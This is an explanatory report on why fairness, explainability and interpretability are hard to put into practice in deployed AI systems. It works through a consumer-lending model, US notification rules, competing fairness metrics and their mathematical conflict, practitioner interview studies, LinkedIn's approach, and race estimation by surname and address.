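# Why fairness, explainability and interpretability are hard to put into practice in deployed AI systems

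## What do fairness, explainability and interpretability require of a system in use?

Responsible AI is the usual name for the principles, rules and work that aim to keep AI systems from harming or wronging people. Fairness, explainability and interpretability are three of the many things companies and public bodies promise under that name. A fair system does not put people at a disadvantage because of race, sex, age or another protected attribute, meaning a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. An explainable system comes with reasons for its outputs that a person can understand, usually produced by a separate method that runs afterwards. An interpretable system lets a person follow how the system itself gets from input to output. A research team can study all three on a fixed dataset with nobody waiting for an answer, but in production, somebody has to deliver them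 every day in a live system whose outputs affect real people.

Consumer lending is a useful example of what fairness, explainability and interpretability require, because the law sets out some of the lender's duties. Suppose a lender builds a model that estimates each applicant's probability of default (failing to repay). If the estimate is above a chosen threshold, the model flags the applicant and the lender refuses the loan.

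### A lender's model, from data to retraining

Work on a loan model starts with records of past loans: what the lender knew about each borrower at the time, and whether the borrower repaid. For fairness, the team has to check whether the records include enough people from every group. *Responsible AI*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning systems, gives the example of a loan model that learns only from high-income neighbourhoods and then penalises applicants from communities missing from the data. Better sampling of past loans does not close every gap, because the lender cannot observe whether the people it refused would have repaid.

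The chapter also has a table of principles and project phases, which marks explainability as "N/A" at data collection. That seems wrong for a lender. A refusal letter can only cite factors that the model used, so choosing the dataset's columns limits the reasons the letter can give. A letter can usefully cite "length of residence", but not the fourteenth component of a statistical compression of someone's bank transactions.

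In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its estimates fit the past outcomes. To pursue fairness, a team can add a penalty for group differences to the quantity that the algorithm minimises, or give extra weight to records from a group that has few. Interpretability depends mostly on the type of model chosen at this stage. A loan officer can trace a points table with ten factors by hand, but not a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, even though each tree alone may be readable.

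Before release, the team tries the model on loans it has not seen and chooses the threshold. Each borrower in the test falls into one of four cells, and the resulting table is known as a confusion matrix. With invented figures for 1,000 borrowers, it might look like this:

| | Borrower defaulted | Borrower repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the borrower | 70 true positives | 45 false positives |
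| Model did not flag the borrower | 30 false negatives | 855 true negatives |

The base rate is the share of people who have the outcome, here 100 defaults in 1,000, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, here 45 of the 900 who repaid, or 5%. Those same 45 mistakes make up 39% of the 115 people the model flagged. Much of the argument about fairness is over whether to divide such mistakes by the number of people who repaid or by the number flagged.

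"Positive" in this table means that the model flagged the applicant, which is bad for the applicant. Many texts, including the textbook chapter, treat loan approval as the positive result, which reverses the positive and negative labels.

For fairness, the team fills in a confusion matrix for each group and compares them. It could require that the model flag the same share of each group (demographic parity), or that true and false positive rates match across groups (equalized odds), though in general it cannot satisfy every such definition at once. Lowering the threshold for flagging applicants catches more defaults but turns away more people who would have repaid, so setting it is partly a decision about who bears the consequences of mistakes. For explainability at this stage, reviewers need a global explanation, which describes the factors that drive the model overall. If the model is interpretable,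 they can read it directly and may notice a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected attribute because the two are correlated.

Once a lending system is in use, US law is unusually exact about what the lender must tell applicants it refuses. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal must come with the specific principal reasons, or with notice of the right to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score is not enough.

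The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds detail specific enough for an engineer to implement. The reasons must accurately describe factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. "Age of automobile" is an acceptable reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, so an applicant can receive a lawful letter and still not know whether the car was too old or too new.

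The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The average can come from applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or from all applicants. If an applicant earned 12 points for length of residence against an average of 30, and 25 for income against an average of 28, the letter lists residence first. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results. The comparison is simple arithmetic for a points table, where every factor has its own score. In a random forest, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so there are no separate scores to compare. The lender then needs a feature attribution method, which divides the credit for one output among the inputs, and has to trust that the division matches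 what the model did.

After release, the team tracks error rates for each group as new applicants arrive, keeps logs that let it reconstruct a disputed decision, and gives applicants a way to contest one. Eventually it retrains the model on newer loans. The new version may rely on different factors and make mistakes about different people, so the team needs to check whether its earlier group comparisons and stock of reasons still hold.

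### Explainability and interpretability trade places

The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) distinguishes interpretability from explainability in a common way. A model is interpretable if its mechanism is plain from its structure, as in a decision tree with few branches. It is explainable if the model, or a simpler stand-in for it, can supply explicit descriptions of what led to a decision. By that standard, the lender's points table is interpretable, while a random forest with an added attribution method is at best explainable. The survey then uses the two words interchangeably, as much of the literature does.

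People who work in the field don't agree on the terms either. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and academics who apply explanation methods to language-processing models. Seven regarded the terms as interchangeable. Ten tied interpretability to a model's inner workings, and ten tied explainability to the reasons for an output, regardless of how the model works inside. At least two people therefore called the terms interchangeable but still defined interpretability by a model's inner workings. The sample is small, but the answers lean towards the survey's distinction.

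The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the terms differently. In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations, explainability concerns "how" the mechanisms of a system produced a decision, and interpretability concerns "why" it was made and what the output means to the user. NIST had earlier drawn on experimental psychology to argue that these are separate requirements, and that interpreting an output means placing it in the context of the system's purpose and the user's goals (NIST, 2021). On this view, a readable points table helps with explainability, while telling the loan officer that about three in ten applicants with a score of 0.31 default helps with interpretability.

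If a contract calls for an "interpretable" credit model, one supplier could build a small decision tree and another could redesign the officer's screen, and both could cite respected sources in support. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still describes the terminology as inconsistent and attributes the differences to the intuitions of separate disciplines. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) says the ambiguity lets some defenders of the field stay "strategically flexible" when critics press them.

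Even if people agreed on what the terms mean, they would still have to decide which question an explanation should answer. Baxter and Autio (2022), in *Challenges in FAccT from Research to Practice to Policy*, a summary of a workshop for practitioners, distinguish asking "Why did X happen?" from asking what to change to get a different result next time. A refused applicant probably wants to know what to change, but US law guarantees only something like an answer to the first question.

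### One list among many

Fairness, explainability and interpretability come from longer lists of principles for responsible AI, which have no fixed length. NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy systems. Fairness is one, and explainability and interpretability together form another. The other five are dependable results, safety, security, privacy, and accountability together with transparency. Allegra Guinan, co-founder of the advisory firm Lumiera, says in MLOps Community's podcast interview *Building Trust Through Technology* (2025) that lists range from three principles to ten and that every major company writes its own.

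Even writers who settle on three pillars choose different ones. *Using Responsible AI to Design a Better Tomorrow* (2022), from the translation company Unbabel, lists fairness, explainability and sustainability, which is largely about the energy used in training. A talk at MLconf, a machine-learning conference, listed explainability, ethics and auditability. Mottram's *The 3 Practical Pillars of Responsible AI*, written for a consultancy, is closer to a compliance checklist, covering who can do what, how decisions are explained, and how limits are enforced. An article on Dataversity lists performance, operations and ethics, with fairness and explainability as parts of ethics.

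All of these include explainability somewhere, but several do not name fairness in their headings. This matters to a buyer because a supplier could satisfy all three of Mottram's headings, with access controls, refusal reasons and hard limits in place, without ever comparing error rates between men and women.

### What production adds

Research papers usually report results on a fixed dataset. NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation, and that the data behind a system can change, sometimes significantly and unexpectedly. A rise in unemployment or an advertising campaign aimed at students would change the lender's data.

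Live data are also messier than research data. Veiber, Allix and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges Towards Production-Ready Explainable Machine Learning*, tried to deploy explanation tools at an industrial partner that used random forests on tabular data, which had missing values and no clean separation between classes. Most of the available tools were designed for text or images, charts that looked impressive on research data came out cluttered, and the partner found the results as hard to interpret as the original model. The report is only two pages long and covers one company, but that company's data sound more typical than the research data.

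Some of the people whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed said that explanations take so long to compute that a system becomes hard to use in real time. How much this matters depends on the product. A lender has 30 days to send its letter, so it can work out the reasons overnight, but an officer on the telephone with a customer cannot wait that long. Feedzai, a financial-crime firm that Unbabel describes, screens transactions in milliseconds.

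Users of a deployed system also react to what they learn about it. Veiber and colleagues' partner worried that clients who could see the model's reasoning would gradually adjust their behaviour to steer its decisions. In lending, explanations are partly meant to change behaviour, for example by prompting a refused applicant to pay off a debt. But lenders don't want applicants to learn only which answer to change on the form.

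Several teams share the work, and none sees all of it. NIST notes that people in charge of one part of the process often cannot fully see or control the others, and that a developer often does not know how its customers will use a system. Guinan describes legal and privacy staff who review suppliers while engineers, under pressure to ship, measure speed and accuracy because nobody has told them what "responsible" should mean. This gap can also affect customer support. By Unbabel's account, when customers complained that the algorithm behind the Apple Card gave men much higher credit limits than women, support agents essentially had to say that they did not know why and could not fix it.

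Finally, mistakes carry legal consequences, and the law can change while a system is in use. For decades a US lender could violate Regulation B, the rules that include the duty to give reasons, without intending to discriminate, if a practice had a discriminatory effect that the lender could not justify. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the CFPB removed it from the regulation in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. Housing and fair-lending groups have sued, and the written arguments run until January 2027. The ban on intentional discrimination remains. But a team that built its group comparisons to guard against disparate-impact claims under Regulation B no longer has that legal reason to run them, though a court may restore it.

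Practitioners have known about most of these obstacles for years. In 2020, Veiber and colleagues called for explanations suited to different audiences and for tests of whether users understood them. Participants in the 2022 workshop said that most development teams still could not see how their models behaved, how fair they were or whether they had drifted. Dhaini and colleagues finished interviewing fifteen practitioners in September 2024. Eleven found current explanation methods insufficient, and the complaints again included explanations that other people could not follow. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) review 161 studies of practitioners in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* and find that awareness has grown and tools have spread over the same period, but that training, support and a fit with daily work are still lacking. A lack of concern or software therefore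 cannot fully explain why these obstacles persist.

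## Why is there no single test for fairness?

Before a team can test a system for fairness, it has to decide which numbers should match across groups. Several choices are reasonable, but in most real settings a system that passes one test exactly must fail another. This conflict is mathematical, so no software tool can remove it.

### Four definitions

In the lender example, F = 1 means that the model flags an applicant, and Y = 1 means that the applicant defaults. P(F = 1 | A) is the probability that the model flags an applicant in group A.

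Written out, demographic parity (also known as statistical parity) is:

P(F = 1 | A) = P(F = 1 | B)

This definition rests on the moral claim that burdens and benefits should fall equally on groups, whatever differences the records show between them. People may hold this view because they think past injustice produced those differences, or because they don't trust the records. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) finds the definition well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting who will commit another crime.

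Equalized odds, or equal error rates, takes two lines, one for each kind of mistake:

P(F = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, B)

P(F = 0 | Y = 1, A) = P(F = 0 | Y = 1, B)

The upper line compares false positive rates. The lower line compares false negative rates (also called miss rates), the share of defaulters the model fails to flag. The claim is that people who would have repaid should face the same risk of wrongful refusal, whatever their group.

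Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who really have the outcome. Equal precision, which many authors call predictive parity, looks like this:

P(Y = 1 | F = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, B)

On this view, a flag should be equally strong evidence of default for everyone. If 80% of flagged men default but only 60% of flagged women do, the lender is refusing women on weaker evidence.

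Calibration applies the same idea to a score S instead of a yes-or-no flag. At every score s, the same share of each group should default:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B)

Calibration guarantees equal precision across groups only when the score has just two values, "flag" and "no flag". Suppose the lender refuses everyone who scores above 0.3, and most refused applicants score about 0.7 in group A but about 0.35 in group B. A calibrated score would then have a precision of roughly 70% in group A and 35% in group B.

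Individual fairness ignores groups and compares people. Similar people should get similar treatment, and a common way to write this is:

|S(x) − S(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

S(x) and S(y) are the scores of two applicants, d measures how much the applicants differ in ways that matter to the decision, and L is a constant that limits how much the scores can differ relative to d. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) gives the example of two equally qualified employees of different genders who should have similar chances of promotion. The principle that like cases deserve like treatment is hard to dispute, but somebody has to define d. They must decide, for example, whether a part-time worker with eight years in the job is similar to a full-time worker with two. Most of the moral disagreement is about how to define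 d, which has to be settled before anyone can run the test.

### Why the definitions conflict

The best-known dispute over these definitions concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that high-risk scores were equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova showed, with data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, that both sides had their facts right. One formula explains how:

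FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the precision and FNR the miss rate. The formula follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the model correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them, the true positives. If a share PPV of all flags is correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Multiplying this ratio by the number of true positives gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

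Suppose two groups of 2,000 loan applicants have base rates of 40% and 20%, and the model has a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 25% in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 800 | 400 |
| Would repay | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Defaulters flagged | 600 | 300 |
| Repayers flagged | 150 | 75 |
| Precision | 600 of 750 = 80% | 300 of 375 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 150 of 1,200 = 12.5% | 75 of 1,600 = 4.7% |

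The formula gives the same answers: 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.125 for group A, and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.047 for group B. A reliable borrower in group A is more than two and a half times as likely to be wrongly refused, even though a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. Demographic parity fails too, because the model flags 37.5% of group A and 18.75% of group B.

The lender could instead hold the false positive rate at 8% in both groups and keep the miss rate at 25%. Precision would then be about 86% in group A and 70% in group B. The lender would be refusing people in group B on weaker evidence, and they could fairly complain.

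In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants reoffended, against 39% of white defendants. Because these base rates differed, any cut-off that gave equal precision had to give unequal error rates. The disparity ProPublica reported could therefore have appeared without any coding mistake or intent to harm at Northpointe.

How much the disparity harms people depends on what happens after a flag. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between groups by the gap in false positive rates times the gap between the two penalties. With false positive rates of 12.5% and 4.7% and penalties a year apart, people in group A who would not reoffend would serve almost a month longer on average than their counterparts in the other group. A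 city that picks welfare applications to investigate, as Amsterdam did, similarly harms the people it wrongly flags. But when a school uses a model to offer tutoring, the struggling pupils it misses are harmed most, so the miss rate matters more.

### How close is close enough?

The conflict disappears in two standard cases, but lenders can't count on either. The first is when base rates are equal, because p/(1 − p) is then the same for both groups. The second is when the model predicts perfectly, though for a yes-or-no flag, 100% precision is enough because then nobody gets a false positive.

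Exact equality may not be necessary, though. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) asked what happens if a team accepts small differences between groups. They took five real datasets, which gave 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected or sensitive attribute. For each, they searched for a list of people to select whose false positive rate, miss rate and precision were all nearly equal across groups, without giving up any precision. They found such a list in 29 of the 32. In data on 30,000 bank customers in Taiwan, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, they found one at every list size they tried. One of the three failures was a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones.

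Bell and colleagues report that a margin of five percentage points was workable when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes 20, but they aren't sure how far these figures generalise. Their result weakens the common view that a team must choose one fairness metric and abandon the others, though there are two reasons for caution.

Bell and colleagues searched for a fair selection using the true outcomes. This showed that one exists, but a lender still has to train a model that can find it without knowing who will default, which is a problem they leave open.

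A margin in percentage points can also hide a large ratio. In the two groups above, suppose precision is 82.5% for group A and 77.5% for group B, and the miss rates are 27.5% and 22.5%. The false positive rates are then 10.3% and 5.6%. The groups are within five points of each other on all three measures, but a reliable borrower in group A is about 1.8 times as likely to be wrongly refused. Whether that counts as approximately fair depends on why the lender cared about false positives.

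### From a promise to a requirement

Engineers rarely receive any of these formulas. *Navigating Fairness* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2024) quotes Microsoft's principle that "AI systems should treat all people fairly" and cites Australia's principle that they should be inclusive and not discriminate unfairly. Requirements for particular products can be just as vague. Boufaied and colleagues cite a sample requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". Read literally, this would stop the lender from considering income or debts.

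A testable fairness requirement for a lending model might state that, among applicants who repay, the share the model wrongly flags may differ by at most two percentage points between men and women, measured every quarter on loans at least a year old. It would also name the person who decides what to do when the gap is larger. Somebody could contest each of the choices in this requirement.

The choice of groups is especially easy to get wrong. Suppose a model flags 30% of younger men and older women, but 10% of older men and younger women, and all four groups are the same size. It then flags 20% of men, 20% of women, 20% of younger people and 20% of older people. A team that checks sex and age separately will miss the differences between the four groups.

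Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues confirmed a related problem in systems that predict which members of a network might connect (*Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, 2026). Each prediction concerns two people, so the relevant groups are kinds of pair, such as two women or a woman and a man. Demographic parity can hold overall while the system keeps ranking some kinds of pair lower than others.

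Checking every combination leaves few people in each group. Two sexes, five age bands and six racial categories make 60 groups, so a test set of 3,000 applicants would have an average of 50 people in each. With a base rate of 10%, each group's miss rate would have to be estimated from about five defaulters. Finer groups can also worsen the conflict between metrics. Bell and colleagues point out that a group's base rate lies between those of its subgroups, so splitting groups can widen the largest gap in base rates but never narrow it.

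Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners, whose projects spanned 23 countries, and asked them what fairness meant. The recruitment messages did not mention fairness, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. Twelve practitioners talked about the quality and balance of the data, ten about how the model behaves, and four about ethics and responsible conduct. One said he was hearing of fairness for the first time. Another thought a model for a Covid-19 dataset was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%.

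Few interviewees had a process for turning a concern into a requirement. Three described measuring concerns and recording them formally. One of them, a data science manager, had put fairness into his team's planning templates and reported results by gender, age and region. Ten looked for imbalances in the data and then decided what to require. Eleven kept requirements on shared platforms such as Jira or Google Drive, but ten said their organisations had no official documentation. When a requirement needed interpreting, technical and domain experts usually did it, and only four interviewees mentioned managers.

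Testing was even more limited. Only two or three people used an explicit fairness metric (the paper's counts differ slightly). The others had no metric, checked informally, or relied on general performance measures such as accuracy, which can be high even when most of the errors affect one group.

When fairness competed with performance, usability or a deadline, 16 of the 26 practitioners left fairness out of the decision. Six treated it as negotiable, for example by delivering on time and telling the customer which problems remained. Four put it first and would extend the deadline. Sixteen also put missing product features ahead of fairness, and one of them called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Another practitioner said there had been no trade-off to make, because the team had no fairness requirement.

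These numbers probably overstate how much fairness is neglected in lending or hiring, because several interviewees worked on remote sensing, wireless communication or similar subjects, where protected groups may hardly come up. The sample is also small and fairly junior, averaging about four and a half years' experience. But the last remark fits what others told the interviewers, which was that deadlines took priority over fairness when there was no written requirement for it.

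### Why a metric is not a legal finding

The law may not settle which metric a team should use. In a 2026 report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology examined whether fairness methods match the way lawyers assess discrimination. She found similarities, but concluded that the methods cannot adequately demonstrate or prevent discrimination. *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article on the university's news site, Cursor, gives her example of a hiring algorithm that selects more men than women. A metric can measure the difference, but it cannot establish whether the employer has a good reason for it, which population to compare with, or what the consequences are for the women who lose out.

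Changing only the comparison population can reverse the result of a fairness test. If 20% of the people an employer hires are women, its hiring looks fair compared with an applicant pool that is 20% women and unfair compared with a profession that is 40% women. If the employer's advertisements discouraged women from applying, the applicant pool is the wrong comparison, but nothing in the model's data will show that this happened.

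Weerts is also sceptical of training an algorithm to perform as well as possible while requiring equal numbers of men and women. "There are a billion ways to achieve that", she told Cursor, and many have little to do with the reason for wanting equal numbers. An employer could meet the target by picking women at random, which would help neither the employer nor the best-qualified women. The institute advises organisations to have at least a lawyer, an expert in the field and a data scientist analyse a system together. It also helps enforce the EU's AI Act, and one of its advisers concluded that regulators, too, should look beyond bias measurements.

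The four-fifths rule is the closest US law has come to a numerical test. As the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission words it, the selection rate for each race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. *FairJob* (2024), which presents a dataset for studying fairness in online systems, describes demographic parity as a stronger version of this rule. If the two groups of loan applicants above were job applicants, and the employer selected everyone the model did not flag, the selection rates would be 62.5% and 81.25%. The ratio would be 77%, just below the 80% threshold.

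US agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a rough guide for spotting hiring practices that deserved a closer look. An employer with a ratio below 80% could still defend its method as related to the job, and one above 80% could still be found to have discriminated. The ratio can also mislead. An employer that accepts 95% of one group and 90% of another passes easily, although it rejects the second group twice as often. With five applicants in each group, one extra rejection can decide the result. A team that adds "ratio of at least 0.8" to its test suite has a useful warning, but passing the test gives it no legal protection, and the law behind the rule can change.

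### LinkedIn's attempt to divide the question

LinkedIn has published one of the more detailed attempts to make the choice for its engineers. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) starts with a recruiter whose search returns 80 men and 20 women. If women make up 20% of the qualified candidates, equal treatment has produced that list. Someone who asks why so few women hold the qualification, or whether the job needs it, may want more women in the results, which would mean treating candidates differently because of their gender.

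According to the paper, engineers lack the context to choose between these views and should not have to. LinkedIn therefore limits the algorithm's task to treating members equally. The company addresses wider goals through what it calls product equity, which covers changes to the product itself, such as telling recruiters that women are underrepresented in a search or letting them hide names and photographs.

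Equal treatment means different things depending on what an algorithm distributes. When LinkedIn members compete for scarce places, as in a recruiter's search results, the company applies what it calls predictive parity, under which members with the same score should have the same outcomes, whatever their group. Chouldechova calls this calibration. When members are viewing recommendations, LinkedIn aims to give every group at least a minimum quality of service. According to LinkedIn, Google tries to equalize false positive rates across groups, while Meta starts from predictive parity but concentrates on cases near the decision threshold.

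LinkedIn tried its approach on People Also Viewed, a feature that suggests more profiles to someone viewing one. Among members with the same score, women made more connections than men, so the model was underrating women. The team measured the gap at 13.3%. It first tried methods that did not use gender, and the best of them left a gap of 10.7%. Adjusting the scores by gender closed the gap on stored data and narrowed it in a live experiment. Clicks and other actions on profiles rose by 2%. The team worried that greater visibility might expose women to harassment, but women accepted a larger share of connection requests and reported slightly fewer as unwanted.

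LinkedIn argues that adjusting scores by gender can be equal treatment, odd as that may seem, because it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. That argument would be risky for a US lender, because adjusting credit scores by sex could itself count as intentional discrimination.

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their definition, which is that equal treatment in this sense can preserve the status quo and even hurt groups that were already doing badly. If a group has rarely used the site, the model has little evidence of its members' success, so it gives even the highly qualified ones low scores. They suggest using perhaps 5% of sessions to show people who might be qualified but whom the model cannot yet score reliably, then training the model on the results.

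The split gives engineers a test they can run, which most of Boufaied's interviewees lacked. It also leaves product managers to settle the harder argument, and the 2023 paper has much less guidance on how to do that, so a company could pass every test of its algorithm while doing little about equity.

LinkedIn has since extended the approach to race and ethnicity. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes tests now running on live ranking systems, covering both the people recommended and the people who see the recommendations. The chosen metrics are still hard to calculate because LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members.

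## How can a team measure unfairness without knowing who belongs to which group?

To compare groups, a team has to know who is in them, and often it doesn't. LinkedIn has race or ethnicity data for only a small fraction of its US members, and American car-loan companies usually don't have it for any of their applicants. A team can estimate the missing labels, ask people to volunteer them, or let a third party hold the data. All of these methods introduce errors, which can make a system look more or less fair than it is.

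### Why the records are missing

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. A note to the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* lists them: race and ethnicity, health, sex life and sexual orientation, political views, religion and similar beliefs, union membership, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify a person. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European lender can compare men with women far more easily than it can compare ethnic groups.

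US lending law goes further. Under Regulation B, a lender may not even ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless an exception applies, such as a test of the lender's own compliance. *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (FDIC, 2024), a manual for bank examiners, lists the exceptions. The ban keeps this information from prejudiced loan officers, but also from anyone who wants to check their decisions. Mortgages are the main exception, because a separate law requires lenders to record race and ethnicity. Campaigners can therefore cite mortgage refusals by race, but nobody can produce the same figures for car loans. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) cites the mortgage figures for the National Consumer Law Center, whose lawyers represent two organisations suing the CFPB.

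Where teams can legally ask people which groups they belong to, most people don't answer. Osoba and colleagues also found that the LinkedIn members who do answer differ systematically from those who don't.

Some companies would rather not know whether their systems are unfair. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) reports that many people contacted for interviews declined, often because they feared their company's name would reach the press. Measuring a disparity also carries legal risk, because it creates a record that a court might see. US authorities reached a $98 million settlement with the lender Ally Financial over racial bias, based partly on estimates of borrowers' race, according to *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023).

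That risk has shrunk for lenders now that Regulation B no longer covers disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

### The EU's permission to test for bias

The EU, by contrast, has widened its permission to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The original AI Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers, the organisations that use a system, and to AI systems that are not high-risk. A bank that buys a credit model can therefore use this data to run its own bias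 tests.

The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the data have strong privacy protection, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
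- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

EU data-protection authorities had asked in January that the permission stay about this narrow, the National Law Review reported. The deletion rule suits a one-off repair better than tests that a team repeats with every new model. The permission also doesn't guarantee that a team will get the data, because applicants can still refuse to state their ethnicity.

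Article 4a also does not require the newly covered organisations to test anything. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias, but this duty will not apply to credit scoring and hiring until December 2, 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Why deleting the attribute doesn't help

A model that never sees race can still treat races differently, so a team without race data cannot assume its model is fair. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) give a clear example in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. They collected car-insurance quotes in 100 North Carolina ZIP codes for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. The quotes varied only by ZIP code, age and gender. They then matched the quotes to 1.85 million registered voters, whose self-reported race the state records.

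The average quote was $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters, and $3.55 higher for Hispanic voters. After adjusting for age and gender, the Black-white gap was still $2.55, so nearly all of it came from where people lived. These gaps are modest, and they are in quotes rather than in what the voters pay. But driving history, credit and choice of car cannot explain them, because those were the same for everyone.

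ZIP code is a proxy for race. An insurer or a lender could drop it, but income, savings and job history also differ between groups, and a lender that dropped everything correlated with race would have little left to predict default with. Some proxies are less obvious. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes a welfare algorithm in Rotterdam that ranked recipients partly by their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. Deleting a column for ethnicity would have left both inputs in place and removed the data the city needed to notice the problem.

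### Guessing race from a name and an address

The most common substitute in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from their surname and where they live. It costs little, because it needs only public census tables and details that a lender already has. The formula is:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ (the sum of that product over all races)

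Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black. An applicant with that surname lives in an area that is home to three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population. Multiplying the surname percentages by these relative shares gives 0.6 × 1 for white and 0.4 × 3 for Black, a ratio of 0.6 to 1.2. The applicant therefore has an estimated 33% probability of being white and 67% of being Black.

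BISG assumes that among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. This is often false, for instance because relatives live near each other. A variant adds first names. Xin and colleagues applied that variant to the North Carolina voters, gave each person the most probable label, and compared it with what the voter had reported. Their counts give these rates:

| Self-reported group | Voters | Labelled correctly | Wrongly labelled white |
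|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | – |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 13% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 32% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 21% |
| Others | 54,639 | 13% | 41% |

Overall, 81% of the labels were right. Xin and colleagues report 73.9% accuracy for Black voters, but that figure is the share of people labelled Black who are Black. The method missed 35% of Black voters and labelled 140,072 of them white.

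Other errors follow from how people get their names. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) points out that a woman who took her husband's surname gets an estimate based on his race. If women in interracial marriages also differ in the outcome under study, the errors will not average out. LinkedIn's earlier design paper, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), acknowledges that BISG also reportedly works less well for younger people, possibly because the surname table dates from 2010.

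### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

Take two groups of 100 applicants. A lender approves 70 people in group A and 50 in group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. The labels are right 80% of the time, whether or not the lender approved the person. The people labelled A are then 80% real members of A and 20% members of B, and the reverse holds for those labelled B:

Labelled A: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

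Labelled B: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%

The measured gap is 12 points. If the lender had decided that anything under 15 points was acceptable, it would have passed.

A team can correct for this shrinkage by dividing 12 by 0.6, but only if the labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome. When they are related, labels with the same 80% accuracy can exaggerate the gap or reverse it. If the 20 mislabelled members of B were all approved and the 20 mislabelled members of A were all refused, the lender appears to have approved 90% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 60 points. If the mislabelled members of B were all refused and those of A were all approved, the rates appear to be 50% for A and 70% for B, so the disadvantaged group looks like the favoured one.

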